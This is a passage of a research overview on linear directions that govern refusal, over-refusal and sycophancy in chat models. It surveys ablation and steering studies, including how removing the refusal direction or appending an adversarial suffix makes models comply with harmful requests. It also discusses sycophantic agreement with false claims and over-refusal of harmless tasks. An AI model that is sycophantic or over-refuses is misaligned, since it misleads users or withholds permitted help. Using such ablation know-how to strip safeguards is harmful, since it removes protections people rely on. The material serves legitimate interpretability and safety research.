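# Single-direction accounts of refusal, and whether helpfulness and sycophancy also divide into judgment and action

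## Activation directions and the test for a two-part trait

A chat model is a language model that its developer has trained further to answer users' requests and to decline some of them. Much of what researchers know about how these models decline comes from studying activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes on its way to each word. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that one direction in the space of activations controls whether a model refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found another direction, which tracks whether the model judges the request harmful. On this account, refusal has two parts, a judgment about the request and a push towards declining it.

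Helpfulness and sycophancy (roughly, telling users what they want to hear) might also divide into judgment and action. When a model agrees with a user's false claim, it may have failed to represent the claim as false, or it may have represented it as false and agreed anyway. The reply looks the same in both cases, but teaching the model more facts would help only in the first. Telling the cases apart takes a few tools, mostly elementary linear algebra, and some care about what each tool can establish.

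### The residual stream and the chat template

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as an embedding of the token, and every layer reads from it and adds its output back. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

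Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, while a feed-forward network (the MLP) works on each token separately. In chat models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so its vector can carry information about all the text before it but not after it. The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position.

The stream is hundreds of numbers wide in small models and can be tens of thousands wide in large ones. No single number in it need mean anything, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore study directions, which are vectors in this space. They take an activation's coordinate along a direction (how far the activation extends along it) to track a concept or behaviour. The idea that concepts line up with directions is a hypothesis.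 *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats it as an approximation that holds in some settings, because of the counterexamples it cites.

A direction is specific to a token position as well as a layer. Developers wrap every message to a chat model in a template: a marker that opens the user's turn, the user's text, then one or more markers that close that turn and open the assistant's. These closing markers, called post-instruction tokens, are the same for every request, but attention carries information about the request into their streams, and the model produces the first word of its reply from the last of them. Arditi and colleagues took their directions from these tokens. Zhao and colleagues compared the last template token with the last token of the user's text. Both positions can carry information from the entire request, but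 a signal can be strong at one and faint at the other.

### Finding a direction and reading it

The usual recipe is difference-in-means. Take a set of examples *A* that has some property and a set *B* that lacks it, record the activation **h** at the chosen layer and token for each example, average within each set, and subtract:

$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A}\mathbf{h}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B}\mathbf{h}(x)$$

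For refusal, Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They computed this vector at every layer and every post-instruction token, then kept the candidate that best switched refusal on and off for another 32 of each. The method is appealing because it requires no training and very little judgment. However, the vector includes everything that differs on average between the two sets, whether or not the researcher had it in mind.

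Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. A value of 1 means they point the same way, 0 means they are perpendicular (orthogonal), and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Unrelated directions are usually much closer to perpendicular in high-dimensional spaces than in two or three dimensions. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a stream 2,304 numbers wide, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative. A cosine of 0.12 therefore indicates a real but weak relationship, while almost any two vectors would have a cosine near zero.

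A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. A difference-in-means vector can do this without training, because its dot product with an activation gives a score for the property. The standard measure of such a score is AUROC, the chance that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A flexible enough classifier can find patterns in noise, so Barez and colleagues recommend using simple probes and comparing each with the same probe trained on random labels.

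### Changing the activations

Reading leaves the model alone. To find out whether a direction matters to the output, researchers change the activations while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{r}$$

A positive α should bring out the behaviour and a negative α should suppress it. This holds on average, but not for many individual samples. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered one Llama 2 chat model on 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about a different behaviour. The vector pushed the answer the wrong way for roughly a third of the samples, ranging from 3% on some datasets to 50% on others. Steering worked best where the two groups of activations separated cleanly along the direction.

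Directional ablation goes the other way and removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction. With $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ for the direction scaled to length 1:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{h}$$

Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction at every layer and every token, so that the model could never represent it. A direction is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it removes the behaviour, and at least loosely sufficient if adding it produces the behaviour. A null result from ablation is weaker evidence than it looks, because models often hold the same information in more than one place, and a behaviour that survives may have relied on another copy.

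Patching copies activations from one run of the model into another, at a chosen layer and token. If copying the vector from a run on a harmful request into a run on a harmless one produces a refusal, then the copied vector was enough to cause the refusal. Because the copied values come from a real run, patching is less likely than heavy steering to push the model into a state it would never reach by itself.

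### Why a readable signal need not be one the model uses

Interventions are needed to show that a model acts on the information a probe finds. Even if a probe reads "the user is wrong" from the activations with 99% accuracy, that may show only that the model has the information. As Belinkov (2021) observed in *Probing Classifiers*, researchers train the probe after the model, so nothing ensures that the model's later layers use what the probe picks out. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes such signals as possibly epiphenomenal, present in the activations without affecting anything downstream.

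A probe can predict a concept accurately even when the representation does not contain it. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports an experiment on such a representation. When the concept was uncorrelated with the model's main task, the probe's accuracy was about 50%, which is chance. As the correlation in the data grew, accuracy rose because the probe used the main-task feature instead. Ordinary safety data has a similar correlation, since the harmful requests in it are mostly the ones the model refuses. A "harmfulness" probe fitted to such data could therefore be detecting refusal.

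A direction can detect something almost perfectly and still fail to control the related behaviour. Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, about places that don't exist ("What is the capital of Norlandia?"). From the fifth layer on, a probe separated real entities from invented ones perfectly (AUROC 1.000). But when they steered with the difference-in-means direction that detected invented entities, the model made up more answers. They built another detection direction from typical opening words, and it had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction that did produce refusals to answer. Its cosine with the difference-in-means detector was only 0.11, though both detected almost perfectly, so many different directions can detect invented entities. In the same model, however, a single direction both detected and switched the choice of output format. Galeone and colleagues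 conclude that the cosine between a detector and a control direction does not predict whether steering will work, so it has to be tested directly.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the features a probe relies on also drive a model's answers. Gemma 2 9B was instructed to answer true-or-false questions wrongly, and a sparse autoencoder split its activations into thousands of narrower features. The features that the probe weighted most and those that the model's answer was most sensitive to overlapped by only about 12%. Removing the shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. On held-out data the gap shrank to about 12% against 8.5%, though the order stayed the same. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study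 of conflicting formatting instructions, the direction that best separated the cases was also not the best one to add to the activations.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats probe results as hypotheses that interventions must confirm. But an intervention such as adding a vector can change several features at once, or work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Barez and colleagues therefore accept successful steering as evidence of causal influence, but not as an explanation, so a direction that controls refusal can still combine two components.

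### Refusal, helpfulness and sycophancy as behaviours

The behaviours need definitions that assume nothing about the model's internals. A refusal is a reply that declines the request, an over-refusal is a refusal of a harmless request, and compliance is a reply that attempts the task. Arditi and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". They acknowledge that this test is crude, since it detects memorised refusals but does not measure whether the rest of the reply is coherent or dangerous.

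Helpfulness involves judgment as well as compliance. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), an early statement of the "helpful, honest, and harmless" ideal, defines it as a clear attempt to do the task or answer the question, concisely and efficiently, as long as this isn't harmful. Meeting this definition requires judging whether a request is harmful. One of the paper's examples also involves judging whether a request is worth doing as asked. If someone asks how to build a website in assembly language, a helpful assistant might suggest a different approach. These are different evaluations, and a model might make either, both or neither.

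Sycophancy is the least settled of these words. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, use it for responses that match a user's beliefs rather than the truth. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) places it at the boundary between social alignment with the user and the model's epistemic integrity, and Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, call it a fragmented construct. The most usable definitions for experiments on activations come from Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. Suppose a user says that 18 − 12 = 5. If the model agrees, although it answers 6 when asked neutrally, that is sycophantic agreement. Without the neutral question, we couldn't tell a sycophantic model from an ignorant one. If the user says 6 and the model agrees, that is genuine agreement.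 Sycophantic praise ("You are brilliant") is exaggerated flattery of the user, and it can accompany a right or wrong answer.

Any of these behaviours may involve an evaluation component, an action disposition, or both. An evaluation component is an internal state that records a judgment about the input, such as "harmful" or "the user is wrong". An action disposition is an internal state that pushes the output towards a behaviour, such as refusing or agreeing. A trait is two-part if it has both and they are distinct.

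### A worked example with two axes

Suppose a model's residual stream has two coordinates. The first records how harmful the model judges the request to be, and the second records how strongly it is disposed to refuse. The model refuses whenever the second coordinate is above 1. A harmful request that it refuses is at (2, 2), and a harmless one that it accepts is at (0, 0).

A researcher who has only these two groups, and does not know the axes, subtracts one mean from the other and gets (2, 2). This vector has a cosine of 0.71 with each axis, so it blends judgment and action equally. It still separates the two groups perfectly. Adding it to the harmless request gives (2, 2), and the model refuses. Ablating it from the harmful request leaves (0, 0), and the model complies. Arditi and colleagues used a contrast of this form, comparing harmful with harmless requests on models that refuse nearly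 everything harmful. However well the resulting vector works, its success cannot show which axis controls refusal.

The researcher needs the other two groups: harmful requests that the model accepts, at (2, 0), and harmless requests that it refuses, at (0, 2).

| Request | Judgment | Action | Dot product with (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Harmful, accepted | 2 | 0 | 4 |
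| Harmless, refused | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Harmless, accepted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two new groups make the blended vector detectable, because it scores them identically. Over all four groups, its AUROC is 0.875 for both "harmful" and "refused". Either figure alone would make the vector look like a reasonably good probe for that property.

Balanced contrasts, which give each group equal weight, separate judgment from action. The two harmful groups average to (2, 1) and the two harmless groups to (0, 1), so their difference is (2, 0), pure judgment. The two refused groups average to (1, 2) and the two accepted groups to (1, 0), so their difference is (0, 2), pure action. If the model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, and the researcher averages them without balancing the groups, harmful minus harmless gives (2, 1.6), which is still mostly a blend.

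The groups are balanced by the researcher's labels, which may not match the model's judgments, and arithmetic can't correct for a mismatch. The model may have accepted some harmful requests because it judged them less harmful. Those requests would then sit at (1, 0), and the contrast for action would be (0.5, 2), which includes some judgment.

The same grid works for sycophancy, with "the user is wrong" as the judgment and "agree" as the action. Sycophantic agreement sits at (2, 2), genuine agreement at (0, 2), and correcting the user at (2, 0). Subtracting genuine agreement from sycophantic agreement leaves (2, 0), which is only the judgment, while subtracting corrections leaves (0, 2), which is only the action. A researcher could reasonably publish either vector as "the sycophancy direction".

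### Four tests for a split

The example suggests what evidence for a two-part trait has to look like.

1. Judgment and behaviour must sometimes disagree. If the groups at (2, 0) and (0, 2) are empty, the two axes can't be told apart even in principle. The disagreement has to be with the model's own judgment, not the researcher's label, so the experiment needs some independent sign of that judgment, such as the model's answer to a neutral question.

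2. Each part must be readable separately. A direction for judgment should rank all four groups by judgment, including the two where behaviour points the other way, and a direction for action should do the reverse. A low cosine between the two directions isn't enough. Braun and colleagues built steering vectors for the same behaviours from the same samples, changing only the format of the prompt, and got cosines anywhere from 0.07 to 0.86 between vectors that steered about equally well.

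3. An intervention must be able to change one part and leave the other. In the example, adding (0, 2) to a harmless request produces a refusal while the judgment stays at 0. Perpendicular directions don't guarantee this in a real network. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that intervening on one of two perpendicular refusal directions changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers, and the effect ran both ways. The experimenter therefore has to measure the judgment as well as the behaviour after each intervention.

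4. The judgment must feed the action. Without this there are two signals in the model but no reason to call them parts of one trait. Suppose a later layer of the toy model adds the judgment coordinate to the action coordinate. Adding (2, 0) early on then gives (2, 2) by the end, and the model refuses. If the experimenter repeats this while holding the action coordinate at its old value, by patching, the refusal should vanish although the judgment is still there. If the model refuses anyway, the judgment is reaching the output by some other route.

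## The direction that controls refusal and the directions found beside it

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one vector whose removal largely stopped refusals and whose addition caused them. Later work has mostly accepted that result but disputed that a single direction controls refusal.

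### Choosing one vector

The harmful training prompts, such as a request for a guide to cheating in online exams, came from collections that researchers use to test safety training. The harmless ones came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions such as "Put together a memorial day speech". There is one candidate vector for each combination of layer and post-instruction token, so a model with 80 layers and five such tokens has 400 candidates.

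Writing out full replies for every candidate would take a long time, so Arditi and colleagues used a shortcut. Chat models open their refusals with a few stock phrases, and the probability of the tokens that begin those phrases approximates the probability of refusing. For Gemma the only such token is "I", as in "I cannot". If $P$ is the total probability of these tokens, the refusal metric is the log-odds

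$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

which is 0 at even odds and positive when a refusal is more likely than not.

They scored the candidates on the 32 harmful and 32 harmless validation prompts and chose the one whose ablation gave the lowest refusal metric on the harmful prompts, subject to three conditions. Adding the direction had to raise the average metric above 0 on the harmless prompts, and ablating it had to leave the model's next-token probabilities on those prompts nearly unchanged. The direction also had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because a vector very late in the network might only block the word "I", which would remove the stock refusal phrase without affecting whatever led to it.

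In nine of the 13 models, the selected vector came from the last template token, and the selected layers ranged from about a quarter to just over three-quarters of the way through the network. Adding the vector to harmless prompts gave an average refusal metric of 7.7 in Llama 3 8B, which is near-certain refusal, but only 0.13 in Llama 3 70B, barely past even odds. By this measure, the evidence that the vector is enough to cause refusal is far stronger for the smaller model.

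### What "necessary and sufficient" means here

The final tests used new prompts. Ablating the vector at every layer and token made the models answer many of 100 harmful requests that they would normally have refused. Adding it at a single layer made them refuse many of 100 harmless requests that they would normally have answered. On this basis, Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal. Both words describe the effects of these interventions on these kinds of prompts. The tests don't show whether other directions would pass them or what this one represents.

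As in the example with two axes, contrasting harmful with harmless requests mixes judgment and action in one vector, and the data could not have separated them. Arditi and colleagues used the refusal metric to filter their validation and test prompts, dropping harmful requests that the model was likely to accept and harmless ones that it was likely to refuse. This is reasonable for showing that an intervention reverses the model's usual behaviour, but it removes the two groups in which judgment and action disagree. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their "refusal direction" might instead represent "harm" or "danger", or might have no simple meaning.

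One of their examples fits the suspicion. Gemma 7B normally lists the benefits of yoga when asked. With the vector added, it declined, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The reply would read the same whether the vector made the model judge yoga dangerous and refuse for that reason, or only made it refuse, and the model then wrote the kind of explanation that usually follows a refusal.

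In a contrary example, Llama 3 70B was asked, with the direction removed, for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat. It neither refused nor complied, but answered that there was no such evidence and explained why the Earth is round. So at least one kind of evaluation, that the user's premise is false, can still shape the answer without the refusal direction. However, this is a single reply, and removing the direction did lower accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Scores on general knowledge and school mathematics stayed about the same in most models.

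A little evidence also comes from a case where nobody edited the activations. In Qwen 1.8B, the smallest of the models, Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests with the same requests followed by a string of text that stops the model refusing. The activations extended far along the refusal direction for the plain requests, but with the string appended they extended only about as far as they did for harmless requests. Random strings of the same length made little difference. If the model still judged the requests harmful, the direction must mostly track the action. But the string also drew the attention of the relevant parts of the network away from the request, so the model may have detected less of the harm. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction later offered the separate reading of the model's judgment needed to decide between these explanations.

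### Cones of refusal directions

Difference-in-means can find only one vector per layer and token. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* replaced it with a search. The researchers required that adding more of a refusal direction steadily raise the probability of refusal, and that ablating it make the model answer harmful requests without changing its behaviour on harmless ones. They turned each requirement into a penalty and adjusted a random vector by gradient descent until the penalties were small.

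The resulting vectors controlled refusal about as well as the difference-in-means vectors or better, with fewer side effects. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the difference-in-means vector cut the TruthfulQA score from 55.8 to 47.8, while ablating the new vector cut it only to 51.4. Across seven models, the drop was about 40% smaller on average with the new vectors. Part of the difference-in-means vector was therefore unnecessary for controlling refusal.

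The researchers then searched for several perpendicular vectors at once, requiring that every mixture of them with non-negative weights also be a refusal direction. These mixtures form a cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. Within the Qwen family, the higher-dimensional cones remained more effective in larger models, possibly because wider residual streams have more room for them.

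Many directions can all be "necessary", as a small example shows. Suppose a model has two unrelated signals, *x* and *y*, and refuses whenever *x* + *y* is above 3. Both signals are 2 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. Ablating either signal from the harmful request leaves a total of 2, and the model complies. Adding 4 to either signal on the harmless request makes the model refuse. Each direction therefore passes both of Arditi's tests, as do the difference-in-means vector (2, 2) and every other direction between *x* and *y*. Together, these directions form a two-dimensional cone.

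The model in this example still decides whether to refuse based on a single total. A cone shows that several directions can affect refusal, but not that the model makes several decisions about whether to refuse.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* addresses part of this problem with a stricter condition. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the activations' cosine with the other unchanged at every layer examined. The researchers found several refusal directions that came close to meeting this condition, though each additional one controlled refusal less well. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together reversed more refusals, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference-in-means vector. Combining difference-in-means vectors from different layers did not help in this way. The researchers conclude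 that distinct mechanisms drive refusal. That seems right for the inputs to the decision, but *x* and *y* in the example are also independent in this sense, and ablating both lowers the total more than ablating one. The result is therefore compatible with several inputs and a single disposition to refuse.

The search used sample refusals and sample answers as training targets, which the researchers generated by adding and ablating the difference-in-means vector. It therefore trained every new direction to reproduce that vector's effects. The researchers note that using the same targets throughout may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. They also selected every direction for its effect on the output, so the search doesn't show whether any of them carries a judgment.

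### Directions from what training changed

A different extraction method comes closer to providing such labels. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests wrapped in disguises such as fiction or role-play. They then fitted a linear map from the model's activations before this training to its activations after it, and split the change into perpendicular components, ordered by size. The largest component predicted refusals accurately in the later layers. Smaller ones responded to recognisable features of the prompt: one was most sensitive to "Imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical", and another to the pieces of the name "ChatGPT", which the disguises often use to set up a role.

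Pan and colleagues also traced how components at layer 14 contributed to the dominant component at layer 25, which predicts refusal. On one handcrafted prompt, the largest layer-14 component contributed 0.52, the role-play component 0.09, and the component for hypothetical framing −0.11, so recognising a fictional frame slightly weakened the refusal signal. This looks like what a two-part trait requires, because internal states that describe the request feed a state that predicts refusing it. However, the evidence comes from one example and relies on an attribution method, and the judgments concern how the request is framed, not how harmful it is.

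A judgment of harm might be missing from their list because the method only picks up what training changes. As Pan and colleagues point out, a model that could already recognise toxic content would not need new directions for it. If the model already had this ability, safety training may largely connect that existing judgment to refusal.

They also found that individual components had almost no cosine similarity with the difference-in-means vector, yet the best of the first 100 components at each layer classified refusals almost as accurately as the vector did. They take this as a sign that the vector aggregates several features. In *SOM Directions Are Better than One*, Piras, Mura and colleagues (2026) treat difference-in-means as the one-point case of a method that fits many points to the harmful activations, and they obtain a family of closely related directions.

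### Eleven kinds of refusal

A chat model may refuse because a request is dangerous, because it lacks a needed ability, or because the request is unclear. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, using 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 benign ones for each kind. Six kinds concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two concern things the model can't do or be, two concern incomplete or unanswerable questions, and the last is over-refusal.

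In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. The safety directions were more similar to one another than to the directions for missing abilities or unclear questions.

Yet the directions had similar effects when added. The test set had 200 prompts, 50 for each combination of whether the prompt warrants refusal and whether the model normally refuses it. Without steering, each model therefore refused 50% of the prompts that warrant refusal and 50% of the benign ones. The table gives these two refusal rates after steering with some of the directions.

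| Direction extracted from | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 |
| Core safety prompts | 100 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 94 / 97 |
| Treating the model as human | 100 / 97 | 88 / 85 | 96 / 100 |
| Incomplete requests | 92 / 94 | 65 / 70 | 50 / 47 |
| Over-refusal | 98 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 96 / 100 |

Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions turn one shared control knob. This is plausible, but these figures alone would be weak support for it, because any differences between directions disappear at steering strengths where a model refuses nearly everything. The better evidence is that refusals of prompts that warrant refusal and of benign prompts also rose together at lower strengths, though more gradually for some non-safety directions. One exception is the incomplete-request direction in Qwen, which had no real effect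 on the refusal rate at the strength shown.

The explanation the model gave did vary with the direction. Directions from prompts that treat the model as human produced refusals that mentioned not being human. Those from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and the safety directions produced refusals that mentioned harm and illegality. Joad and colleagues describe these as differences in style. They could equally reflect different evaluations, since "this is illegal" and "I don't understand the question" are judgments about a request. The experiment can't distinguish between these interpretations, because a model can write a reason without having acted on it.

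Ablation separated the directions more clearly. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, refusals of harmful requests fell sharply and over-refusals fell towards zero. But the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the non-safety prompts, so something other than the safety direction must support those refusals.

They then built a direction from a mix of prompts of all 11 kinds. On a shared test pool, removing it reversed 87% of refusals in Qwen, 70% in Llama and 81% in Gemma. Most directions built from a single category reversed far fewer, and the one from core safety prompts reversed only 12.5%, 14% and 2%. These low figures are hard to reconcile with the collapse of safety refusals in the other test, so the size of the safety direction's effect remains uncertain, but the mixed direction's advantage is much clearer.

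A little arithmetic shows why mixing would help. Suppose each category's direction is the sum of a shared part and a part of its own,

$$\mathbf{r}_k = \mathbf{c} + \mathbf{s}_k$$

where all the parts are perpendicular and equally long. Any two of these directions then have a cosine of 0.5, in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues measured. Take an activation from one category, **c** + **s**₁, and ablate the direction of another, **c** + **s**₂. This only halves the activation's component along **c**, because the removed direction points partly elsewhere. Averaging all 11 directions keeps **c** at full length and shrinks each **s** to an eleventh. Ablating that average removes the shared component completely. If a model needs most of **c** to refuse, single directions will transfer poorly and the mixture will work almost everywhere.

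### The shared core and what it contains

Joad and colleagues looked for such a shared part directly with sparse autoencoders, in which only a few of the many features are active at once. For each category, they ranked features by how much more often each was active on prompts the model rightly refused than on benign prompts it answered. A small set of features ranked high in many categories, while many others ranked high in only one or a few, such as features linked to legal disclaimers or to replies saying that the model does not understand.

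Steering with the average of a category's top ten features raised refusals in Gemma and Llama much as the original directions did. Random features had much weaker effects. The top features also reconstructed the original directions well, with average cosines between 0.85 and 0.97. Directions with moderate cosines to one another can therefore be different mixtures of overlapping features, with the shared features causing most of the effect on refusal.

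The core could include a broad judgment that something is wrong with the request, alongside a disposition to decline it. When Joad and colleagues had a language model describe the most widely shared features, many of the descriptions were about harmful requests, illicit content and disinformation. Some features seemed to concern harm in one dataset and missing abilities in another. One argument for identifying the core with the disposition alone, and the tail with the reasons, is that an incomplete question isn't harmful, so whatever its refusal shares with a refusal of hate speech can't just be a judgment of harm. But the shared part could still include the broader judgment that something is wrong.

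The way they selected features makes this hard to resolve. They compared prompts that warrant refusal and are refused with benign prompts that are answered, so judgment and action again agree in both groups. They used the mismatched groups only to test interventions. They also read activations only at the token just before the reply, and they note that features driven by the request might be easier to see at earlier tokens.

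In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) reduced accidental differences between the two sets of prompts by building matched pairs from a template. For ambiguity, they compared "When did the 2006 film Casino Royale come out?" with the same question without the year. For missing knowledge, they replaced a real name with an invented one, and for harm, they replaced a harmful task with a harmless one. In Qwen3-4B, directions from 64 matched pairs changed the model's behaviour more than directions from separately collected prompts did. Each direction also affected the other two kinds of abstention, which again suggests a shared component. But matching doesn't separate judgment from action, because the model declined every harmful test prompt before any intervention, so harm and refusal still occurred together.

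Over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request, is one case where the judgment of harm and the act of refusing might separate. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied it in Llama 3.1 8B with tasks such as translating an alarming sentence or analysing its sentiment. They subtracted the average activation for benign requests that the model answered from the average for those it refused. Both groups are labelled harmless, so the subtraction should cancel out harm and leave the act of refusing.

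The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the ordinary refusal direction at layer 17. It also changed from task to task. The over-refused requests stayed close to answered requests for the same task instead of clustering near the harmful ones. Ablating the ordinary direction reduced harmful refusals more than it reduced over-refusals. Maskey and colleagues conclude that over-refusal occupies more dimensions and that one direction can't capture it.

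This doesn't fit the simplest two-part account well. If over-refusal were the same disposition as ordinary refusal with the judgment of harm missing, its direction should be stable across tasks. If the model mistook these requests for harmful ones, the activations should move towards the harmful group. Neither happened cleanly. However, the labels don't record the model's own judgments, and a model might judge an alarming sentence slightly harmful, by an amount that depends on the task. The comparisons also mix text from different datasets. Maskey and colleagues found that a probe could tell over-refusals from harmful refusals perfectly at the first layers, and they accept that it may have been detecting differences in wording. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) raises the wider possibility that refusal due to safety training differs from refusal in general,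 which includes declining harmless requests when a prompt instructs the model to.

### Whether compliance is a state of its own

All these experiments treat helping as what happens when refusal is absent. Helping could instead have its own internal state, which a model has to enter just as it has to enter refusal. An action disposition has to push the output towards something, so if compliance is only the lack of refusal, helpfulness may have no separate action disposition.

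Ablation seems to give only weak support to the idea that helping is just the absence of refusal. The model usually helps once the refusal direction is removed, even though ablation doesn't push it towards helping. But a disposition to help could lie along some other direction that the ablation leaves intact.

Recent work on activation basins could, in principle, provide a more direct test of whether the refusal direction blends judgment and action. A basin is a region of activation space that the model's layers compress, so that different starting points end up close together. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found that small changes to an activation have little effect on later computation, as if the layers were correcting errors. This correction was weaker along directions built to isolate one feature than along mixtures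 of two such directions. If the refusal direction is a mixture of judgment and action, the layers should correct small changes along it more strongly than small changes along either part.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, mapped such regions along the refusal direction itself. They start from an activation **x** and move around a circle that keeps its length fixed:

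$$\gamma(\theta) = \lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert\,(\hat{\mathbf{x}}\cos\theta + \mathbf{u}\sin\theta)$$

Here **u** is the direction of interest, scaled to length 1, and θ is the angle turned towards it. They pass every point on the circle through several layers and measure how quickly the output changes with θ. Slow change indicates a basin, because the layers are pulling nearby activations together, and a stretch of fast change marks the barrier between two basins.

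In Llama 3 8B, they examined each token of the model's replies along the harmful-minus-harmless direction. When the model explained why the sky is blue, its activations sat in one basin, and many tokens had a second, shallower basin further along in the refusal direction. When it refused a request about poisoning someone, its activations sat in a deep basin on the refusal side, and there was often a shallow one on the other side. When they moved only the first token of the reply to the sky question into the refusal basin, the model refused, and most of its later tokens fell on the refusal side without further steering.

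On this account, compliance is a distinct state, as refusal is, and a model must be pushed past a threshold to leave it. If compliance were only the absence of refusal, we would expect steering to change the behaviour gradually. A threshold would explain why weak steering often does nothing and stronger steering changes the behaviour abruptly.

The refusal maps are limited evidence, however, because they come from three example replies in one model. Finlayson and colleagues also find that activations from natural text in general sit in basins, so the basin on the compliant side may just be where the model's activations go whenever it writes ordinary text, and have nothing to do with helping. Testing this would require comparing helpful replies with text that neither helps nor refuses. The later tokens are also weak evidence of stability, because once a reply has begun with a refusal, the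 words already written make the model more likely to continue refusing.

The quantitative evidence for basins in the same work comes from languages. English, Chinese and Greek text occupied separate basins, so Finlayson and colleagues chose a steering strength for each token that would move it into the Chinese basin. Compared with the best fixed strength, this reduced the share of non-Chinese output from 11.2% to 10.6% on Wikipedia text and from 8.2% to 6.6% on other web text. The gains are modest, but they were predicted from the geometry. Nobody has yet reported a comparable test for refusal, so the idea that compliance is a distinct state is a reasonable hypothesis with very little evidence so far.

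### Refusal in models that write out their reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, so a refusal can also depend on what the model has written. A written judgment can influence the answer through attention, even after an experimenter has changed the activations that first produced it.

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B away from refusal on 100 harmful requests, all of which it normally refuses, and varied its reasoning. At the best layer, the steered model complied with 39% of the requests when its original reasoning was held fixed, 70% when it had no reasoning, and 94% when it wrote new reasoning under steering. The unsteered model complied with 48% when given this new reasoning.

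The original reasoning therefore helped preserve refusal despite the steering, and the steered reasoning produced part of the steering's effect on its own. In the examples Yang and colleagues inspected, the original reasoning dwelt on ethical objections that the steered reasoning left out. That would fit a judgment stored in the written reasoning, but they did not check whether the pattern held beyond these examples or whether deleting the objections would change the answer.

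Their study also shows that detecting refusals by stock phrases, as Arditi and colleagues did, can miss most refusals by reasoning models. In 50 replies labelled by people, this method detected 36% of the refusals, while a model trained to classify safety detected 84%.

Itai and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode on and off, and steering changed abstention in nearly the same way in both modes, with average correlations of 0.94 and 0.93 for their two measures. The model wrote new reasoning in every steered run, which resembles the condition where Yang and colleagues reached 94%. The two papers' findings about reasoning seem opposed at first, but they agree if one direction can control a reasoning model's refusals only when the written reasoning is free to change along with the activations.

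## How judging a request harmful was separated from refusing it

To distinguish judging a request harmful from refusing it, Zhao and colleagues (revised July 2026) made nearly the same comparison as Arditi and colleagues, but at two places in the prompt. They also collected the requests that this comparison leaves out, which are harmful ones that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. They used three chat models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

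### The end of the request and the end of the template

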